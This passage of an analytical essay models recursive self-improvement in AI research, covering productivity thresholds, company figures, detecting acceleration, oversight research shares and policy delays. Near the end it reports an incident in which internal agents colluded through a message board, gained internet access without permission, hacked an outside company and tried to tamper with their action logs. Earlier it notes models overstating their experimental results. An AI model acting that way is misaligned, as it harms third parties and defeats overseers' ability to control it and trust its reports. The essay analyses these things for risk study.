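The derivation is valid, and its inputs give roughly the observed rate of progress. If efficiency triples and training compute grows 4.5-fold in a year, the index should rise by 17 points. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the actual trend for Anthropic's models before late 2025 at 15.5 points a year.

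### Whether AI has reached the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that productivity gains have not reached the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, but reaching the threshold would have required a nearly 12-fold gain over the same 16 points. Chan and colleagues also write that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but they cite this same work.

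The 9% is an average, and the most recent points may have been worth much more than the early ones. If the gain per point rose steadily from zero, the latest point would be worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gains are growing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Other errors make these estimates too high. Staff probably overestimate their gains, and their labour is only one input to research. If labour accounts for half of research effort, a fourfold gain in productivity only doubles the effort. Each point is then worth 4% on average, and the latest point is worth 9%. The figures also describe different systems, because staff rated Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points run up to Claude Opus 4.8.

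The threshold depends on r, which depends on how fast algorithms have improved. The table uses estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research effort assumed to triple each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs only) | 0.37 | 52% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 20% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 17% |
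| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 14% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 8% |

With the highest estimate, 9% per point would be enough. But tenfold gains in efficiency, together with the usual growth in compute, would have raised the index by about 25 points a year, much faster than the trend before late 2025. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If all of Anthropic's research effort grew that fast, the requirement would rise from 17% to 21%.

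Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate v, which needs no survey. A company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to how much that input contributes. So v equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers times the value of better AI relative to more AI. Older studies put that relative value at 0.15 to 0.3, so one index point is worth as much as 16% to 35% more copies of the AI.

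This method gives more reason for scepticism. If AI labour accounts for 10% of research spending, one index point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. At the higher relative value, AI labour would have to account for at least half of the spending to reach the threshold, and at the lower value even all of it would fall just short. These relative values may be too low because they come from 2023, before AI agents could do hours of research work. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine authors, call the calibration a very loose first draft and say its most uncertain link is the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress.

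### What the companies' figures measure

Leading developers published many figures about their use of AI in their own research in 2026, but few correspond to a model parameter. Chan and colleagues collected several. Anthropic released others in *When AI builds itself*, and OpenAI published more in *Research acceleration* (2026) and a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Decrypt covered Google DeepMind's October account in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

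| Reported figure | Nearest parameter | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI completed 1% of research work with only high-level supervision in March, 26% in August | Automated share of tasks | How much AI sped up the rest |
| OpenAI: agents completed 23% of the two- to four-hour tasks they received in March, 46% in October | Automated share, by task length | Tasks that staff did not hand over |
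| OpenAI: the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices | AI labour's share of spending | Total research spending |
| OpenAI: agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday | Ratio of AI to human labour | How much useful work the agents did |
| Anthropic: engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | None | The value of the extra code |
| Google DeepMind: 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute | Automated share of coding | How long the human part took |
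| Google DeepMind: an internal capability index rose steadily | Pace of progress | Growth in staff and compute |

Putting a company's reported figure straight into an equation can be misleading. If Anthropic's 26% is used as the share of tasks automated in Tadepalli's model, with his baseline elasticity of substitution, even unlimited AI labour would raise research capacity only 2.2-fold. That ceiling is too low if AI also speeds up people's work on the other 74%, as Anthropic's staff say it does.

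The trend is just as hard to extend. The share reaches 90% around September 2027 if it rises by the same number of percentage points each month, but around January if it follows an S-curve through the same two points. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The last tasks may also be much harder to automate than the first.

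OpenAI's success rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. The overall average depends on the mix of tasks, so it can rise just because staff hand over more easy ones. A model with bottlenecks needs the rate for each type of work, weighted by how much time people spend on it.

OpenAI's spending figure of $2,400 a day may be more useful, because Cunningham and colleagues had found no data on AI labour's share. It comes to $600,000 a year over 250 working days. If a researcher costs $1 million in pay and uses $1 million of compute for experiments, AI labour would be 23% of the total. Each index point would then add about 3% to 7% to research effort by the spending method. But the two $1 million figures are illustrative, and list prices probably exceed what OpenAI pays to run its own models.

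### From faster staff to faster progress

A company's staff can work much faster without its AI improving much faster. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that speeding up engineering 1.6-fold speeds up AI progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. The gain in AI progress is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and AI also improves through more training compute and data.

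Estimates vary widely of how much AI progress speeds up when staff become more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling the pace of progress would take staff who work about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that it would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what it was then observing. Anthropic's staff have since rated themselves 12 times as productive with its best internal model. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of staff speed, a 12-fold gain would make progress 2.9 times as fast by Redwood's estimate and 1.6 times as fast by Anthropic's.

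The ratings are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to the staff survey's size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such surveys. Changes in the ratings are more informative if the same bias affects all of them. The Indian Express reports that the 12-fold rating was double the rating staff gave Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. To meet the threshold, that doubling would have to come from a rise of at most 4.5 index points, even if labour were the only input to research.

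In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's top executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He gave no figure that a modeller could use. The two statements can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because AI could supply much of the extra effort that harder ideas require while the capability index keeps rising at its old rate.

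Tests of AI working alone suggest where a bottleneck might be. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. The average speed-up was about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In this test, the goal is fixed and the computer can check every attempt.

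Epoch AI set a more open-ended problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. None of these percentages corresponds to a parameter in a model of self-improvement, because a single invention does not show how often AI could produce others or how much they would speed up research.

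The contrast fits what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. AI might rapidly get better at optimising code and algorithms, which is enough to keep the loop going, while its other abilities improve slowly. Or the loop might stall for lack of new methods. Anthropic's data on research judgement are somewhat more encouraging. At 129 points where a researcher had taken a detour, Claude Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. But Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human had gone wrong, and another copy of Claude judged the proposals.

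### How a doubled pace can fall short of an explosion

METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This estimate comes closest to measuring the pace of progress itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. If efficiency normally triples in a year while compute grows 4.5-fold, efficiency accounts for 42% of progress. For progress to be 1.9 times as fast with compute growth unchanged, efficiency would have to be growing about three times as fast as before.

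Feedback below the threshold could produce an acceleration of that size. If outside inputs keep growing steadily and r × u × v is below 1, feedback eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by

1 / (1 − r × u × v)

A product of ½ doubles the growth rate, which then stays constant. The survey-based 9% per point gives a product of 0.56, which makes efficiency grow 2.3 times as fast, or about four times as fast if we also count the better AI researchers that come from growing training compute. So even a correct measurement of today's pace cannot show whether the loop is self-sustaining. Showing that requires checking whether the pace keeps rising after allowing for growth in staff and compute.

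The size of the acceleration is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate also depends on when the acceleration started. In the data that Anthropic published in April, progress sped up 1.86-fold if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it changed with Claude Opus 4.6.

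A company that adopts a speed-up of exactly 2 as a warning level will have trouble knowing when it has reached that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report.

The shape of the capability trend may be more informative than its slope. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability, including a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. Three of the measures had accelerated, but two separate straight lines predicted unseen data best. This favours a change in slope, like the one reasoning models would cause, over a steady approach to a singularity. It is only weak evidence against a feedback loop that became strong recently. Hyperbolas also have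 a poor forecasting record, even when they fit past data. Li and colleagues cite a 1960 paper that fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and dated the singularity to 13 November 2026.

### When improvements arrive by chance

Research progress is irregular, so a few quick successes could look like an explosion, and a few slow months could hide one. Li and colleagues use their model of randomly timed discoveries to work out how long it takes to tell the difference. Each discovery multiplies A by 1 + h and, if λ is greater than β, raises the average rate of discovery by a factor of e^ℓ, where

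ℓ = (λ − β) × ln(1 + h)

Watching the process does not make a forecast of the singularity's date more precise relative to the time remaining. If each discovery improves A by 10%, the standard deviation is about 14% of the average time remaining, both at the start and shortly before the end. The typical error is therefore about seven weeks when the average time remaining is a year, and about four days when it is a month. This assumes that the forecaster knows all the parameters exactly.

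Li and colleagues also calculate how many discoveries an observer must see to tell rising rates from a constant one. For small ℓ, the number is approximately

n = (12 × z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

where z is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real acceleration. The formula has a simple origin. After k discoveries the two hypotheses differ by k × ℓ in the logarithm of the rate, and the evidence from each waiting time grows with the square of that difference. Adding these squares up to n gives about ℓ² × n³ / 3, which must reach (2z)².

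If λ − β = 0.39, the value from Chan and colleagues' example, and h = 0.1, then ℓ is 0.037 and n is 29. If A starts at a pace that would double it every 4.5 months, a discovery would arrive every 19 days at that pace, and 29 of them would take 18 months. With feedback, they take 11 months on average. By then A has grown 16-fold, and an average of 5.8 months remain before the singularity.

| Gain from each discovery | Discoveries needed | Average time to detection | A at detection | Average time left |
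|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6 times its start | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 29 | 11.2 months | 16 times | 5.8 months |
| 100% | 8 | 16.8 months | 256 times | 2.2 months |

Smaller discoveries require a larger sample but give earlier warning because they arrive much more often. If progress depends on rare breakthroughs, most of the explosion is over before the observer can be confident that it has begun. Weak feedback is also slow to detect. With 10% discoveries and a λ − β of 0.1, the observer needs 71 discoveries, which take 32 months, although 33 months then remain.

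The test is harder in practice than this calculation suggests, because the formula assumes that observers know the starting rate and the size of ℓ and see each discovery when it happens. Outsiders see model releases and papers instead. Even papers are difficult to count. OpenAI's October release of mathematics contained 722 manuscripts, which Li and colleagues describe as 372 families of related results, and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. The test also cannot identify the cause of an acceleration, since ever faster hiring would raise the rate of discovery too.

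### The data that would help most

A company could measure v directly by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing how much progress they make. If the models are five index points apart, teams with the newer one would have to be about 2.2 times as productive as the others to meet the 17% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial of this kind. The trial would be expensive, and teams would have to keep their results from one another while it lasted.

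Companies already hold other data that would narrow the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving, and for the share of technical advances that AI produced. METR saw internal figures on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and spending on AI agents, and records attributing progress to particular staff. It found no bottleneck likely to halt progress within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence.

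Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis. Chan and colleagues propose a partial solution in which companies report standard indicators to governments and independent auditors. Auditors could then check an estimate without publishing the methods behind it.

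The division of research spending is probably the easiest of these figures for companies to share, and it alone can change a model's conclusion. To estimate r, a modeller needs the growth of total research effort, which is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. Suppose that over a year staff double, compute for experiments triples, compute for running AI researchers grows tenfold and algorithmic efficiency triples.

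| Share spent on staff | On experiments | On AI labour | Growth in research effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 2.8-fold | 1.08 |
| 25% | 35% | 40% | 4.4-fold | 0.74 |

Outsiders could see identical progress in both cases, yet after full automation progress would accelerate in the first and slow down in the second. Companies would need to report the split every year, because AI labour's share is changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

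## Using the models for decisions about risk

A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know how long AI will take to get from one dangerous level to the next, how far the leading developer will be ahead of its rivals, and whether safety research will finish in time. The date of a singularity is of little use for this decision. The AI Futures Model helps with the first question because it dates a series of milestones. Most other models include only one developer, so they can't estimate its lead, and hardly any include a measure of safety. Users have to add these parts themselves, although a basic version takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

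### What a lead of a few months is worth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Suppose a follower repeats the leader's path three months later. The table gives the leader's AI level, A, as a multiple of the follower's. All three paths start at a pace that would double A in 4.5 months, and the super-exponential one uses Chan and colleagues' value of 0.39 for λ − β.

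| Months since the leader automated its research | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 14 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 84 |

If A is the efficiency of AI researchers, the leader on the super-exponential path gets 84 times as much work from the same chips in month 16. With a nine-month lead, the multiples in month 15 would be 1.7, 4 and 120.

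On every path, the leader can stop for three months before the follower catches up. But stopping in month 15 gives up a 16% advantage under linear growth and a 14-fold advantage under super-exponential growth, so faster progress makes it more tempting to keep going.

Real followers don't repeat the leader's path exactly. One that starts level with the leader but works at 80% of the leader's pace would reach the singularity 4.2 months later. A follower may also copy the leader's work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker US models to learn from and less to steal. In that case, a pause would shrink the lead by less than the table suggests.

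### When AI speeds up safety research less

Ord expects RSI to speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up technical safety research, deliberation inside companies, or society's ability to understand and respond. Even constant speed-ups can then reverse the order of events.

Suppose people working without AI would need 24 months to build a dangerous system and 18 months to learn how to control it. Safety research would finish six months early. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research four times as fast, building the system takes 2.4 months and learning to control it takes 4.5, so safety research finishes about two months late. To finish in time, safety research would need a speed-up at least 75% as large as that of capability research.

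Some safety work may also need a fixed amount of calendar time. If AI cannot shorten three of the 18 months, the safety work takes 6.75 months. Even unlimited AI labour could not bring it below three months, which is still too late, so the developer would have to delay the system.

Ord considers even a constant tenfold speed-up dangerous. If A used to double every year, it now doubles every five weeks. The time between visible harm at level 8 and catastrophe at level 16 falls from a year to five weeks, and a three-month lead puts the leader's A at 5.7 times the follower's instead of 1.2 times. If a law takes 18 months to pass, A grows as much in that time as it would have in 15 years at the old pace. A policy that took effect only if r were above 1 could fail to apply in this example, because progress does not accelerate after the initial jump.

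### A fixed share of effort for oversight

Li and colleagues add a second equation to the fully automated model. They let S stand for oversight, meaning the ability to align, monitor and control AI systems. AI researchers improve both S and A, and the developer always assigns a fixed share of them, θ (theta), to oversight:

dS/dt = c_S × S^(1 − β_S) × (θ × k × A)^λ_S

Oversight research has its own duplication parameter, λ_S, and idea-difficulty parameter, β_S. Li and colleagues prove that as A approaches its singularity, the ratio of S to A falls to zero if λ_S − β_S is smaller than λ − β, and rises without limit if it is larger. The share θ affects the long-run outcome only if the two differences are equal.

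The table gives the ratio of S to A when both start at 1, λ and λ_S are 1.40, β is 1.01, and the constants are equal.

| A | Harder oversight (β_S = 1.2), 10% share | Harder oversight, 50% share | Easier oversight (β_S = 0.8), 10% share | Easier oversight, 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 4.6 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 28 |

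When oversight is the harder problem, it falls behind whether it gets half of the workforce or a tenth. At the critical balance, where β_S is also 1.01, the ratio settles at 1 with half of the workforce and at about 0.05 with a tenth.

The share still matters a great deal before the long run arrives. When A is 1,000 and oversight is harder, the larger share produces 13 times as much oversight. With easier oversight and a 10% share, oversight eventually catches up, but only after falling to a tenth of A, which may be too late. A larger share also slows capability research. Assigning half of the workforce to oversight makes the singularity take 2.6 times as long, or 44 months instead of 17. (This uses the doubtful λ of 1.40. With a λ of 0.5, it would take only 1.4 times as long.)

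A developer could instead raise the share as A grows. With Chan and colleagues' values, growth is exponential instead of reaching a singularity if the developer assigns 47% of the workforce to other work when A has grown tenfold and 85% when it has grown a thousandfold. But oversight can still fall behind. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, 90% of the workforce is on oversight when A is 100 and 99% when A is 10,000. If S also starts at 1, the ratio of S to A falls from 0.13 to 0.014 between those two points, because oversight problems get harder so quickly.

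These results rest on strong assumptions. One is that AI systems work as honestly on oversight as on capabilities, although the purpose of oversight is to find out whether they can be trusted. Others are that better oversight never leads anyone to stop or change course, and that neither kind of research has to wait for experiments. Li and colleagues also say that they assume S/A measures whether oversight is adequate, and that their theorem does not imply that fixed safety spending is useless. They recommend measuring how well oversight research responds to extra labour and how quickly it gets harder, as well as how much money it receives.

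### Why a six-week delay might cost only days

Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Model this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

The effect is so small because other research continues during the delay, and the January training run can use all the better algorithms that research produces. If training efficiency triples each year, it rises by 13% in six weeks, so a run that would have taken 100 days can reach the same quality in 88. The new model then arrives 30 days late instead of 42. During those 30 days, researchers lose only the extra help the new model would have given them. If it would have made research 8% faster than the existing model does, they lose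 about 2.4 days of progress.

The 8% is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that the dangerous system comes from a later training run, which starts on schedule. If the January model were the dangerous one, the delay would postpone the danger by about a month.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, objects to delaying training because it creates an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better methods waiting for the next run. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up with where they would have been. How far Anthropic can catch up is in dispute. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei's view that smaller-scale research will recover some of the delay but by no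 means all of it, while Lifland's figure implies that about 94% of it disappears. Both could be right, since a company can finish its next model a month late and still reach dangerous capabilities almost on schedule.

Lifland's estimate also suggests that a six-week delay would take away little of Anthropic's lead, because it would postpone the most powerful systems by only 2 to 3 days. Amodei, however, called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay would give Anthropic six weeks to improve security and alignment before training begins, a benefit that the change in the arrival date does not capture.

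### Waiting before a new model assists research

Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. A waiting period applies to each new model, so its effects accumulate. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for two milestones, along with estimates for superintelligence from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

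| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both use the AI Futures Model. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model that has completed its wait, and that model is only slightly behind the newest one.

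How much less an older model contributes depends on the speed of progress. A model that is two months out of date contributes 6% less than the newest one if AI's contribution to research doubles every two years, and 50% less if it doubles every two months. The AI Futures Project therefore argues that people who doubt that RSI will be rapid have less reason to oppose such a rule, since they should expect it to have little effect. Its own best guess is a much longer wait of nine months.

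The estimates also depend on how much of the research effort comes from the newest AI. In a separate model by Li and colleagues, AI supplies all of the labour and nothing else limits research. Under these assumptions, a fixed delay rules out a singularity, as it does in Ord's model. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, a two-month delay increases the time needed for a thousandfold gain in A from 15.5 months to about 28. That extra year is about three times Gould and Bostock's figure. The effect is smaller in the AI Futures Model partly because compute for experiments limits progress there, so using slightly older AI slows research less.

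Gould and Bostock compare their result with Amodei's hope that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and conclude that the current proposals would not add that much time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The models can estimate the delay but not how much risk each extra month removes, so they cannot settle this disagreement.

The timing of the extra time also matters. The AI Futures Project considers a rule under which companies may use only about 5% of their compute to improve capabilities. A constant limit like this adds most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. A waiting period allows faster progress at that stage and slows it more later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with safety research.

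Slowing AI development can also lengthen the period of danger. In the AI Futures Project's illustration, three companies are each allowed to run a risk of roughly 1% a month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Over 18 months, the total chance of a takeover is 42%. If regulation stretched that period to three years under the same monthly limit, the total would rise to 66%. A regulator that sets a monthly limit therefore also needs to forecast how long the dangerous period will last.

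### Whether institutions set the pace of harm

All of these calculations assume that harm follows as soon as AI reaches a dangerous level of capability. On the opposing view, outside institutions and the slow adoption of technology set the pace. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because scientists need time for experiments, companies need to build supply chains for specialised materials, and new products have to comply with regulation. AI may also become superhuman in a few fields long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

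Suppose that a harmful technology needs five years of AI progress and then five years of construction and adoption. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast, the harm arrives in five and a half years instead of ten. Further acceleration can bring it forward by at most another six months, so whether r is above or below 1 hardly affects the timing. Someone worried about this technology would do better to study the factories and approvals it requires.

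This argument is much weaker for harms that need few outside steps. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Slow adoption by the rest of the economy offered no protection because the agents ran inside OpenAI.

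A model for decisions about risk therefore needs a separate delay between capability and harm for each kind of harm. If that delay is close to zero, as for some cyberattacks, speeding up AI progress tenfold brings the harm ten times sooner. In the ten-year example, the same speed-up brings it only 1.8 times sooner.
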